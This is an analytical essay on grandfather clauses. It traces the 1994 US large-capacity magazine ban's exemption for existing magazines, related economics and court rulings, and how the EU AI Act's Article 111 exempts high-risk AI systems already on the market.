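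The Post later revised its figures. *During federal gun ban, data show drop in high-capacity magazines*, a summary from IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists, gives the low as 9% and dates the start of the decline to around 1998, four years into the ban. The one-point revision does not change the basic pattern, but describing a rise from 9% to 22% would be wrong because those two numbers come from different versions of the analysis.

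The number of guns fell and then rose again, as the share did. According to The Trace (2019), a news outlet that covers gun violence, Virginia police recovered 944 handguns with large-capacity magazines in 1997, 452 in 2004 and 986 in 2009. The state had no magazine limit of its own in those years, so a change in state law cannot explain the fall.

The timing is the best reason to think the federal ban had an effect. A gradual change in policing or in criminals' tastes might explain a decline, but such a change would be unlikely to reverse just as the ban expired. Garen Wintemute, who headed a violence research programme at the University of California, Davis, told the Post that he had doubted in 1994 that the magazine ban would make a difference, and called the Virginia pattern potentially "a pivotal piece of evidence". The increase after 2004 extended beyond Virginia. George Mason University's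 *Mason study calculates rise of assault weapons and high-capacity semiautomatic weapons* (2017) reports that the share of gun crimes involving high-capacity semiautomatics had grown by 33% to 112% since the ban expired, depending on the place and type of crime.

But the Virginia figures have the same weakness as the figures for all guns in Baltimore. Police seized the vast majority of the guns for illegal possession, not after assaults, robberies or shootings. The share among guns used in violent crime might have followed a different path, as it did in Baltimore. There is also no state without the ban to compare Virginia with, because the ban was federal.

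The share of guns with large-capacity magazines can fall even if the number of those magazines doesn't. Suppose 25 million of a country's 140 million guns have large-capacity magazines, which is about 18%. If people then buy 40 million new guns with ten-round magazines, the share drops to 14%, although all the old magazines are still there. This could affect police figures fairly quickly, because many crime guns are recent purchases. Koper and colleagues cite an ATF analysis of 17 cities in which guns less than three years old made up 22% to 54% of those seized, depending on the age group of the person who had them. The Virginia decline is therefore compatible with the estimate that the number of exempt magazines hardly changed.

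In the last months of the ban, nearly ten years after the cut-off date, customers could still buy exempt magazines over the counter and use them in new guns. In July 2004, Marcus Nance bought a Glock pistol and two extended magazines from a shop in Roanoke. Three nights later he fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding two. Police checked the sale and found it legal, Fallis and Grimaldi report, because the magazines dated from before 1994.

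### How much the exemption explains

Koper and colleagues conclude that the immense stock of pre-ban magazines, enlarged by imports, is probably why criminals' use of large-capacity magazines did not fall. This is plausible, but exempting existing stock does not always have that result. The Act also exempted existing assault weapons, and their share of gun crime fell by 17% to 72% in the six places the researchers studied.

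Two differences probably matter here. Americans owned around 1.5 million assault weapons, compared with at least 25 million large-capacity magazines, and an assault weapon cost hundreds of dollars. A small, expensive stock is much easier to exhaust than a large, cheap one. (The comparison isn't perfect, because manufacturers sold legal near-copies of the banned guns. In Milwaukee, counting these copies turns a 17% fall into a 2% rise.)

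The import surge of 1999 fits poorly with part of the researchers' explanation. If a shortage had been limiting criminal use, millions of extra magazines should have increased it, but the police records showed no increase. Perhaps criminals already had as many magazines as they wanted. In that case, the original stock was enough to keep use high in the 1990s, and the imports would have mattered mainly later, by delaying scarcity.

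Substitution may also explain the weak results. Criminals who gave up assault weapons could switch to other guns with large-capacity magazines, and in the four places with magazine records, steady or rising use of such guns offset the decline in assault weapon use. That switch was so easy only because the magazines were still on sale, so it counts against the exemption. Criminals could also switch to ten-round magazines and reload. This would have reduced the use of large-capacity magazines, so it cannot explain why use stayed high, but it could explain why a successful ban might prevent few injuries.

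Any effect of the ban on injuries was likely to be small. In a study of handgun attacks in Jersey City, Reedy and Koper found that attackers fired more than ten shots in about 3% of gunfire incidents, and that these incidents accounted for nearly 5% of the people shot. Koper and colleagues therefore treat a 5% reduction in gunshot victims as a reasonable upper limit on what the ban could achieve, and expect the real effect to be smaller. Even if every pre-ban magazine had vanished in 1994, the change might have been too small to detect. The share of violent gun crimes that ended in death was 2.9% in both 1992–1993 and 2001–2002.

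Opponents of magazine limits often cite the evaluation as proof of failure. *Written Testimony of David B. Kopel* (2013), submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee, opens with the evaluation's statement that "we cannot clearly credit" the ban with any of the recent drop in gun violence. The quotation is accurate, but the researchers' main reason was that use of the magazines had not yet fallen, and they thought a definitive judgement premature. Their result is therefore good evidence that the ban did not quickly reduce gun violence, but weak evidence about the effects of a ban that removes the magazines.

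Poor data make it hard to conclude more. Large-capacity magazines were spreading quickly before 1994, so steady use after the ban might mean that it had stopped an increase. Koper and colleagues accept that the ban could have slowed the growth in use, sped it up for a while by causing a production boom, or done nothing. They also could not tell whether criminals had acquired their magazines before or after the ban. Someone who already owned one in 1994 could have used it in a crime in 1997 whether or not the law allowed him to keep it. Ending the exemption would have closed the legal market at once, but many magazines would have stayed in circulation illegally.

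The ban's short life overlaps with the exempt stock as an explanation, because ten years is short only relative to how slowly that stock disappears. At a 2% yearly loss, half of the original magazines would still exist after 34 years. Christopher Koper, the evaluation's lead author, told the Post in 2011 that the ban was perhaps "finally starting to make a dent" when it ended. By 2019 he was more definite, telling The Trace that it had helped prevent crimes committed with the magazines.

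After 2004, manufacturers could add to the stock again, so later restrictions began with more magazines in circulation. Maryland adopted a new magazine law in 2013. An analysis of police records by The Trace (2017) found that three years later, 22% of the guns Baltimore police recovered had large-capacity magazines, four percentage points more than in the year the law passed. Bradley Buckles, who directed ATF from 1999 to 2004, thought Congress should have kept the federal magazine ban. But he told Fallis and Grimaldi that with so many millions in circulation by 2011, a new ban probably wouldn't make any immediate difference "over the course of 20 years".

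## Why lawmakers exempt what already exists, and how later magazine laws narrowed the exemption

Congress could have avoided the problem of exempt stock by banning possession of every large-capacity magazine in 1994, whatever its age. That would have required the owners of at least 25 million magazines to give up something they had bought legally. Lawmakers seldom do that, for several reasons. Owners relied on the old law, and the Constitution may require the government to pay for what it takes. Altering something old to meet a new rule costs more than building something new that meets it. Enforcement against scattered owners is expensive, and a bill that spares them gets more votes. These reasons are independent, and a good reason to exempt an existing power plant may be a poor reason to exempt a magazine.

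### Owners relied on the old law

People who buy something legal usually expect to keep it, and may have spent a lot of money because of that expectation. If governments often defeated such expectations, people would be reluctant to invest in anything that lasts.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow made the classic objection to such exemptions in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Businesses regularly lose money because a rival invents something better or customers' tastes change, and nobody expects the government to compensate them. Kaplow argued that governments should treat losses from a new law in much the same way, because people who expect to bear such losses will plan for them.

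Suppose a factory costs 100 to build. It will earn 130 if its process turns out to be safe, but only 40 if the process is harmful and the government bans it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the factory will earn 85 on average, so a sensible investor won't build it. If the government promises to exempt the factory from any ban, the factory will earn 130 either way. The investor will build it, and the neighbours will bear the harm if the process is harmful.

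Kaplow also thought that private insurance and varied investments could usually protect people from this risk better than the government could. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues, however, that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt house out of the premiums from thousands of others, but a new law causes losses to many policyholders at once. Shavell concludes that governments should generally soften legal change, and mentions delayed implementation and grandfathering as ways they already do so.

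This reply is a good one for a family with all its savings in one business, but it is weak for magazine owners, who hardly need insurance against losing something so cheap.

Reliance also doesn't justify exempting everything that existed on the day the Act became law. Many people who bought magazines in the summer of 1994 were probably betting on the exemption rather than relying on the old law. Congress could have discouraged this by choosing an earlier cut-off date, such as the day the bill was introduced. The same would apply to developers who hurry to deploy AI models before a deadline.

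### Altering old things costs more

An architect can add a sprinkler system to a new building by changing a drawing, while the owner of a finished building has to open up the ceilings. The benefit of altering an old thing may be smaller too. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) notes that for someone who already complies with an old rule, the benefit of complying with a new one is only the improvement over the old. If a factory already has a filter that catches 80% of its smoke, a new filter that catches 95% removes only another 15%, but the owner has to pay for the whole filter. For these reasons, Shavell concludes that grandfathering is sometimes desirable.

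Suppose an existing machine has ten years left and does harm worth 4 a year. Bringing it up to a new standard would avoid harm worth 40 but cost 60, while building a new machine to the same standard adds only 20 to its price. The government should therefore apply the standard to new machines and exempt the old one, because altering it would cost more than the harm avoided.

But this assumes the exemption does not affect how long the old machine stays in use. A replacement now costs 20 more than it would have without the standard, so the owner has a reason to keep repairing the old machine. If it runs for twenty years instead of ten, it does harm worth 80, and altering it for 60 would have been worthwhile, provided the altered machine lasted as long. The break-even point is fifteen years (60 divided by 4), so in this example the exemption becomes the wrong choice once it lengthens the machine's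 life by more than half.

A deadline can make the exemption worthwhile again. If the exemption ends after ten years, the old machine can do only 40 worth of harm, so making the owner alter it on the first day would again cost more than it saves. But the owner may have to replace the machine earlier than they would like, and the example leaves out that cost.

The cost argument is weak for magazines, since an owner could cheaply replace a thirty-round magazine with a ten-round one. The replacement holds fewer rounds, but that is the purpose of the rule. No earlier federal law limited capacity, so old magazines did not already provide part of the rule's benefit. The point about longer life is more relevant, because handgun magazines stayed more expensive for years after the ban began, which gave owners a reason to repair worn ones they might otherwise have thrown away.

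### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Shavell names air pollution as an area where this analysis suggests reforms, and economists have studied exemptions most closely there. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet federal emissions standards but exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. States could still regulate the old plants. Legislators expected these plants to wear out and cleaner ones to replace them, much as old magazines were supposed to disappear after 1994.

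Many of the old coal plants ran for decades. In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins explains why this kind of rule can be self-defeating. When the standard depends on a plant's age, owners delay replacing old plants, which makes the rule less cost-effective in the long run. Under some conditions, total pollution can even be higher than it would have been with no rule. This could happen if a new plant would have been much cleaner than the old one even without the standard, but the owner decides not to build it because of the cost of meeting the standard.

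Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz, two law professors, make a similar argument about the same plants in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007). They focus on new source review, a permit system that Congress added in 1977 for new plants and old ones that undergo major modifications. Routine maintenance does not count as a modification, so owners had an incentive to describe large projects as maintenance.

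In the best-known dispute, a Wisconsin utility wanted to replace major parts of a coal plant whose units dated from 1935 to 1950. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to treat the work as routine, and in 1990 a federal appeals court agreed on that point. Without a limit like this, a company could replace an old plant piece by piece and never lose the exemption.

The exemption probably wasn't the only reason old plants survived. Their owners had already paid for them, and coal was cheap. Even so, a legislature that assumes old equipment will retire on its original schedule is likely to underestimate the harm, because the exemption delays retirement.

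In 1990 Congress covered old power plants without requiring each of them to install the same equipment. It capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let their owners trade allowances. An old plant could keep running, but its owner needed an allowance for every ton it emitted.

### Enforcement and votes

Police cannot search every home for magazines, and nobody has a list of owners. If lawmakers expect many people to ignore a possession ban, an exemption avoids turning those people into offenders.

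But an exemption makes the rest of the law harder to enforce. In 2000, California banned the manufacture, import and sale of large-capacity magazines but let owners keep those they had. Police officers told the legislature that enforcement was "very difficult", according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025). An officer who found a thirty-round magazine had to establish when and how its owner got it. Under a possession ban, the magazine itself is the evidence, so police can act on those they find during other work.

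There is also a political argument for exemptions. Existing owners know what they would lose and can vote against the people responsible, while most future buyers don't yet know that a ban will affect them. An exemption removes the best-organised opponents and may win some over. The owner of an exempt old power plant, for example, benefits from a standard that makes it more expensive for competitors to build new ones.

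Supporters of a bill may reason that a law with an exemption is better than no law, and that they can remove the exemption later. But every attempt to narrow the federal magazine exemption between 1998 and 2001 failed, and California took sixteen years to remove its own. While an exemption lasts, the people who benefit from it have a reason to defend it.

### Narrower exemptions

A legislature can spare existing owners with a narrower exemption than the 1994 Act's. Other laws have limited who can keep or pass on an exempt item, or how owners can prove that it is exempt.

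| Law | Could existing owners keep the item? | Could they pass it on? | Was there a register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal machine-gun freeze, 1986 | Yes | Yes, with federal approval | Yes |
| Federal magazine ban, 1994 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maryland, 1994 (over 20 rounds) and 2013 (over 10) | Yes | No | No |
| California, 2000 | Yes | Not by sale within the state | No |
| California, 2016 | No, from July 2017 | Only to a licensed dealer, or out of state | No |
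| New Jersey, 2018 | Generally no | Only to someone with a special licence | Only for exempt guns |

The 1986 freeze on machine guns is as generous to owners as the magazine rule was, but the register keeps new guns out of the exempt group. A buyer has to apply to ATF, supply fingerprints and pay a $200 tax before the transfer, which keeps the register up to date. Legally, the gun is its receiver, the numbered part that houses the mechanism, so an owner can replace a barrel or a spring without raising doubts about whether the gun is still the exempt one.

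Forty years after the freeze, people still trade the old guns legally, often for tens of thousands of dollars, and nobody throws away something so valuable. A register keeps an exemption from spreading, but it doesn't by itself end it. Congress also already had a 52-year-old register of these guns when it imposed the freeze, and it had nothing like that for magazines.

Maryland took the opposite approach in 1994. It barred transfers of magazines holding more than 20 rounds, including old ones, and kept no register. An owner could keep such a magazine but could not legally sell it to a neighbour. Feinstein and DeGette proposed a similar rule for the whole country in 1998. The advantage of this rule is that police who witness a sale have witnessed an offence, whatever the magazine's age. But most sales have no witnesses, and someone caught with the magazine afterwards can say they have had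 it for years.

(Maryland's limit also complicates the evidence from Baltimore during the federal ban. Some of the fall in large-capacity magazines there in 2002 and 2003 could be due to the state law.)

California tightened its law in stages. After the sales ban of 2000, it also prohibited buying or receiving the magazines, through changes in 2010 and 2013. In 2016 the legislature banned possession from 1 July 2017, and voters then approved Proposition 63, which added a possible jail term of up to a year and called the old exemption for owners a "loophole". Owners had to permanently alter their magazines to hold ten rounds or fewer, sell them to a licensed dealer, take them out of the state, or hand them to the police for destruction.

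One argument for applying a magazine ban to existing owners is that some of them commit the crimes the law is meant to prevent. About three-quarters of mass shooters had their weapons and large-capacity magazines lawfully, according to evidence accepted in the Ninth Circuit's *Duncan v. Bonta* (2021), an earlier ruling in the same case. Others take them from lawful owners, as did the man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 with guns and magazines stolen from his mother. A ban that exempts existing lawful owners doesn't address either group. This argument is weaker for ordinary gun crime, where the offender is less likely to have bought the gun legally.

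New Jersey's 2018 possession ban lowered the magazine limit from 15 rounds to 10. Owners could surrender their magazines, disable them, alter them, or transfer them to someone with an "assault firearm" licence. The last option was of little use, because no individual has received such a licence since the state created it in 1990, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Strikes Down New Jersey's Restrictions on Semi-Automatic Rifles* (2026). The state kept a small exemption, with compulsory registration, for guns whose magazines held up to 15 rounds and could not be altered. This fits the cost argument, since the exemption covers only owners who would lose the use of their gun by complying.

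State limits have become more common. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit counted eight states besides California with significant restrictions on large-capacity magazines, and by 2025 it counted thirteen.

### Baltimore after Maryland's 2013 law

Maryland lowered its limit to ten rounds in 2013, after the Sandy Hook shooting. The law banned making, selling or transferring larger magazines but again let owners keep theirs. Even so, the share of guns recovered in Baltimore that had such magazines had reached 22% by 2016. That was nearly 450 guns, the most in the seven years of police records that The Trace obtained.

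About 40 of these magazines held thirty rounds or more. Maryland had banned transfers of magazines that size since 1994, so their owners had either kept them for 22 years, bought them elsewhere, or broken the law.

The exemption is only one possible cause. Marylanders could still legally buy large magazines in other states, and most of the out-of-state crime guns that police recover in Maryland come from Pennsylvania and Virginia, which don't ban the sale of these magazines. The attorney general's office also thought that people had stocked up just before the law took effect. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University traced guns recovered in Baltimore after the law passed and concluded that nearly all of them had come from other states or from sales in Maryland before the law began, but that finding doesn't show how many came from each source.

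Three years is in any case a short time, because the guns that Maryland police submitted for tracing in 2015 had first been sold an average of twelve years earlier. Even a complete halt to new supply in 2013 might not have been visible by 2016. The Trace also had no comparison city, so we can't tell whether the share would have risen faster without the law. The figures do suggest that a transfer ban in one state works slowly, if at all.

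### *Duncan v. Bonta*: is there a right to keep the magazines?

Virginia Duncan, several other Californians and the California Rifle & Pistol Association sued over the possession ban in 2017, and a federal judge blocked it shortly before it was due to take effect. The case has since moved between lower and higher federal courts several times. The plaintiffs argue that the ban violates their Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms and takes their property without compensation.

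In *Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told judges to ask first whether the text of the Second Amendment covers what a person wants to do. If it does, the government has to show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. The Ninth Circuit had upheld California's ban in 2021 under an older test. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration, and on 20 March 2025 an eleven-judge panel upheld the ban again, seven to four.

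The majority held that a large-capacity magazine is an accessory, not one of the "Arms" in the text. It accepted that if a gun needs a magazine to work, its owner must have a right to some magazine, but it found no gun that needs one holding more than ten rounds. It also held that the ban would be lawful even if the text did cover these magazines, because American governments have long restricted especially dangerous uses of weapons and regulated components needed to fire them, such as gunpowder.

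Judge Patrick Bumatay, in dissent, found nothing in that history similar enough to a ban on common magazines. Judge Lawrence VanDyke argued that courts have no workable way to separate the necessary parts of a gun from the optional ones. His objection is serious, since almost any part has a less capable substitute. But the majority's second reason doesn't depend on that distinction.

On 17 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reached the opposite conclusion about New Jersey's ban. It ruled ten to five that magazines of any size are arms, and that a state can't ban arms in common use for lawful purposes (California Rifle & Pistol Association, *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners*, 2026). It also rejected the comparison with old gunpowder laws, because those laws were meant to prevent fires. The ban stays in force for now because the court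 suspended its ruling while the state asks the Supreme Court to review it (Knapp, *New Jersey assault weapons ban remains in effect*, 2026).

Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, the size of the stock matters legally as well as practically. As evidence of common use, the majority cited an estimate of more than 100 million thirty-round magazines for AR-15 rifles alone. Judge Cheryl Krause objected in dissent that counting items in circulation rewards manufacturers for flooding the market before legislators can act, as the Duke Center for Firearms Law explains. If the majority is right, a legislature that waits, or that lets a large stock build up under an exemption, may lose the power to ban the item at all. This problem is specific to the Second Amendment, and most products have no comparable protection.

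### Does the state have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". If that covered bans on possession, a state would have to either exempt old magazines or pay owners for them. The district court accepted the owners' claim in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2021 and again in 2025 for the same reasons.

American courts recognise several kinds of taking, and the judges considered three:

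- In a physical taking, the government occupies property or acquires it. The judges found that California acquires nothing in any meaningful sense, even if an owner chooses to hand a magazine to the police. They added that a state does not have to pay everyone who owns a drug when it makes the drug illegal.
- A regulation can also be a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of the property. Here owners could alter their magazines, sell them to a dealer or move them to another state, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence that dealers would refuse to pay.
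- A regulation that leaves some value can still go "too far", depending partly on the owner's losses and on what they could reasonably expect when they invested. The plaintiffs had no evidence on this either.

The ruling is narrow because the plaintiffs challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that it would be a taking in every case. The Ninth Circuit left open whether an individual owner with evidence of a real loss could win. The option to sell also loses value as more states adopt similar bans and the number of buyers falls. The judges replied, correctly, that dealers could still sell to buyers abroad or to people who remain exempt, such as retired police officers, but those buyers might not pay much for millions of second-hand magazines.

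Still, on this reasoning a state can generally end an exemption without paying owners, as long as it leaves them some choice about what to do with their property. The First Circuit has said that a similar challenge to Rhode Island's ban would probably fail, and the Third Circuit rejected one to New Jersey's ban in 2018. In 2026 the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's ban on other grounds, so it did not return to the question. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, avoiding compensation is therefore not a strong reason to exempt old magazines.

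### The Supreme Court in December 2026

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear two assault weapons cases, *Viramontes v. Cook County* and *Grant v. Higgins*, but only on whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles. The owners in *Duncan* had asked the Court to consider both magazines and compensation, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026), but the Court neither accepted nor rejected their petition. In August their lawyers described the petition as on hold until the rifle cases are over and urged the Court to hear the case immediately. The petition was still pending on 4 September, when the California Rifle & Pistol Association (2026) filed a brief in the rifle cases, and the Court still appears to be holding it.

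CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) reports that the justices seemed closely divided when they heard the rifle cases on 2 December. A decision is expected in June, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026). A ruling for the rifle owners would probably help the magazine owners too, particularly if the Court measures common use by the number of items in circulation. But it need not settle whether a magazine is an "arm", and it is unlikely to address compensation. The Court could then send *Duncan* back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider again, more than nine years after the plaintiffs first sued.

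## How AI laws treat systems already in service

Legislators writing rules for AI have to decide how to treat existing systems, as Congress did with magazines in 1994. The European Union has dealt with this in more detail than most, in Article 111 of its AI Act, which contains several grace periods and one exemption with no end date. A July 2026 amendment lets many more systems qualify for the exemption.

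The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. It prohibits a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for uses listed in an annex, including hiring and some kinds of biometric identification, or AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as certain medical devices and toys. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use training data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.

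Most of the dates in Article 111 depend on when a provider placed a system on the market, which means first made it available in the EU. For high-risk systems, they can also depend on when the provider put the system into service, which means supplied it for its first use.

### What Article 111 does with older systems

Lawmakers rewrote the second paragraph of Article 111 and added a fourth in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They left the first and third as they were. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* has all four paragraphs, which give these dates:

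| Paragraph | Systems or models | Cut-off date | What happens to older ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components of certain large EU databases, such as the Visa Information System | 2 August 2027 | They must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| 2 | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | They stay exempt until their design changes significantly |
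| 2 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | They must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| 3 | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | They must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | They had to start marking their output by 2 December 2026 |

Only the exemption for high-risk systems is a grandfather clause. The other rows are grace periods.

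The exception for public authorities means the Act can treat two customers of the same product differently. From August 2030 a city council's hiring software must comply, while a supermarket can keep using an identical older copy. The council's deadline may also help the supermarket's job applicants, because a provider that wants to keep its public customers will have to make the product comply and may not want to maintain a non-compliant version for everyone else.

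Paragraph 3 applies to models and paragraph 2 to systems, so their effects on a single product can differ. Suppose a company built a hiring system in 2026 on a general-purpose model from 2024. The model's developer has to comply by August 2027, but the hiring system stays exempt. Rules for the model only partly make up for that exemption, because a developer can document a general-purpose model properly without checking whether one customer's product ranks job applicants fairly.

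Paragraph 4 settles part of an older dispute about the transparency duties that the Act sets for some systems that are not high-risk. Chatbots, for example, must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and generators must mark their output as artificial. The original Article 111 did not mention these systems, and Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on that text, described two readings of the omission. Either the duties would cover all existing systems from 2 August 2026, because nothing exempted them, or Article 111 was a full list of the older systems that the Act covered, and older chatbots were not on it.

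The new paragraph fits the first reading much better, because a deadline for older generators would be pointless if the Act did not cover them. But the four extra months applied only to marking output, so older chatbots have presumably had to identify themselves as AI since August.

### No exemption from the prohibitions

The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to a system whatever its age, because Article 111 does not affect them. The July amendment added prohibitions on "nudification" apps, which generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

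A provider breaks these rules by placing on the market, or putting into service, a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that merely uses a system breaks them only if it uses the system to produce such material.

A company that has sold a nudification app since 2024 gets no protection for new sales, because the Act never exempted prohibited practices. A photo studio that bought the app in 2025 may keep it on its computers but may not use it to undress people without their consent. Unlike the 1994 magazine ban, the Act therefore bans use but not possession. It also does not cover personal, non-professional use, so prosecuting a private person for using an old copy at home would require national criminal law.

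### How the delay moved the cut-off date

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. As the first date approached, the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were behind schedule, and so were some of the national authorities that would supervise providers. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

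This postponement enlarged the exempt group because lawmakers also moved the exemption's cut-off date. The original paragraph 2 exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Lawmakers replaced that fixed date with the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply, which is 16 months later for listed uses. If they had changed only the starting dates for the duties, a hiring system launched in early 2027 would have been free of those duties for some months and would then have had to comply.

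For AI in regulated products, the amendment delayed the duties by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, but moved the cut-off for exempting existing systems by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028. Under the original text, the maker of an AI diagnostic device that went on sale in September 2026 would have had eleven months to make it comply. Under the amended text, the maker never has to, unless the design changes significantly.

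The new wording also ties the exemption's cutoff to the date the high-risk duties begin, so if the EU postponed those duties again, the exemption would automatically cover everything launched during the extra time.

There is a reasonable argument for moving both dates. A provider that launched a system in early 2027 under the old cut-off would have had to design it before the standards existed, and might then have had to rebuild it within the year. A later deadline for such systems, perhaps in 2029, would have avoided this unfairness and waste, but lawmakers exempted them indefinitely.

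Nobody has counted the high-risk systems on the EU market, so the number of exempt systems this adds is unknown. If providers launched 50 new ones a month (an invented figure), 16 extra months would add 800. AI companies also have far more notice than magazine makers, who knew about the 1994 bill but could not be sure when or whether it would pass. The EU published its new dates 16 months ahead for listed uses and two years ahead for products.

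### One sale can exempt every later copy

The 800 in that example are products, and a provider may sell each of them to any number of customers. Whether the exemption covers those later sales depends on what Article 111 means by a "system", which could be each copy or the design that all the copies share.

EU product law normally applies to each item separately when it is placed on the market. If a factory makes the same kettle for ten years, a kettle sold in the tenth year has to meet that year's rules. On this approach, a copy of a hiring system sold in 2031 would be a new item, and the AI Act would cover it.

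The European Union chose the other approach in recital 39 of the amending regulation. If a provider has lawfully placed "at least one individual unit" of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date, other units of the same type and model share the exemption. The provider may keep selling them without additional obligations or certification as long as the design stays the same.

A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but it can't override the articles. Article 111 doesn't mention units or types. A court could reject the recital's reading, but this seems unlikely, because the article's wording is open enough to allow that reading and lawmakers added the recital to clarify this point.

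Recital 39 calls the arrangement a "grace period", which is misleading because it has no end date except for systems intended for public authorities. For private customers it is a grandfather clause, and a more generous one than the magazine exemption. The 1994 Act exempted individual magazines, so it banned new copies of old designs. If Congress had exempted designs, as the EU has, manufacturers could have kept making every magazine design they had sold before 13 September 1994. The ban would have affected only new designs and would probably have achieved little.

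Importers could add to the stock of pre-ban magazines, but factories could not. Under recital 39, by contrast, the number of exempt copies of an AI system can rise every year after the cut-off date. The exempt group shrinks only when a provider stops selling a design and its customers stop using it, or when someone changes the design enough to lose the exemption.

Still, there is a good practical reason to exempt software by type, which is that it is often unclear what counts as a single copy. A company that runs a hiring system on its own computers may have one installation and 500 customers, and it may move that installation to a new server every few months. If the law exempted individual copies, officials would have to decide whether each new customer or server was a new unit.

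The Act's exemption also avoids the problem ATF had with unmarked magazines. An official needs to know only when the first sale took place and whether the design is still the same, not when somebody made a particular copy. But the evidence for both will mostly be in the provider's own files. The Act's registration rules for high-risk systems don't apply to exempt ones, so there will be no official list of exempt systems, just as there was no list of pre-ban magazines. A regulator who doubts a November 2027 sale date will have to look at contracts and invoices, and one who doubts that the design is unchanged will need an old version to compare with the current one.

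Exemption by type also makes it easy to qualify. A manufacturer that wanted a million exempt magazines had to make them all before the deadline, whereas an AI provider needs only one lawful sale. The recital does not address sales made only for show, such as a single copy sold to a friendly customer on 1 December 2027. A court might well refuse to count such a sale, but providers and regulators won't know until a case comes up.

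### A hiring system first sold in November 2027

Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants, and sells three copies to private employers that month. It then wins 100 new private customers each year from 2028 to 2031 without changing the design. Hiring is one of the listed uses, so the cut-off date is 2 December 2027.

If no customers have left, the company has 403 at the end of 2031, all using an exempt system. An exemption for individual copies would have covered only the first three. A two-year grace period like the one for general-purpose models would have ended in December 2029, and by 2031 the Act would have covered all 403.

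The exemption helps the employers as well as the company, because Article 111 applies to "operators", a term that includes businesses that use a system and those that sell it. An employer with an exempt system does not have to follow the Act's rules for users of high-risk AI, such as those on human oversight. Job applicants would still have some protection, because data protection and discrimination laws apply whatever the age of the software.

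If the company also sells to a city council, that sale has been subject to the Act since 2 August 2030.

Suppose a competitor launches a very similar product in January 2028, two months after the first. The competitor has to pay for documentation, risk management and a conformity assessment for as long as it sells the product. An employer choosing between the two in 2031 might well find that the first product, which never went through the assessment, is cheaper. Owners of old power plants had the same advantage over anyone who built a new one, though they could not make more copies of an old plant.

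The first company keeps its advantage only until it significantly changes the design. If it does so in 2029, it must comply with the high-risk rules in full. Deciding how large a change must be to count as significant is difficult, especially for software that providers update constantly.

### Loophole or legal certainty

Critics noticed the effect of the delay before it became law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 "a loophole" and "a weak spot", according to Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the original Act, also used the example of hiring software. She said that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the Act "indefinitely" unless someone substantially altered it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns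 against corporate lobbying, expected that a large part of the high-risk systems launched before then would never have to comply. (Soares gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities, but that is the date for the large EU databases. The official text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030.)

Hogan Lovells had made a similar criticism of the original Act, although law firms like it advise the companies that benefit. When the EU tightens product safety rules, it normally sets a later date by which non-compliant products must leave the market. Article 111 sets no such date for most high-risk systems. The firm found this particularly hard to explain because the article's next paragraph sets one for general-purpose models. It also asked whether the exemption gave older systems an unfair advantage.

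Lawmakers justified the exemption in *Recital 177* of the original EU Act as a way to provide legal certainty, give businesses time to adapt, and avoid disrupting the market, partly by letting people keep using the systems they have.

A fixed deadline would provide legal certainty at least as well as an exemption for existing systems. It is fair for a company to want to know, when it invests in a product, which rules will apply to that product. A provider that has to comply by August 2030 knows when the rules will apply, while one whose exemption lasts until a "significant" change has to guess whether a regulator will consider its next update significant. The need for time to adapt is likewise a reason for a grace period, not a permanent exemption.

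Continuity is the best of the three reasons. Some older systems could probably never comply. A provider may not have kept records of the data it used in 2019, or may have gone out of business, leaving a hospital with working software that nobody can put through an assessment. A deadline would force the hospital to replace it. The same argument is used to exempt old buildings from sprinkler rules, and in some cases it must be right.

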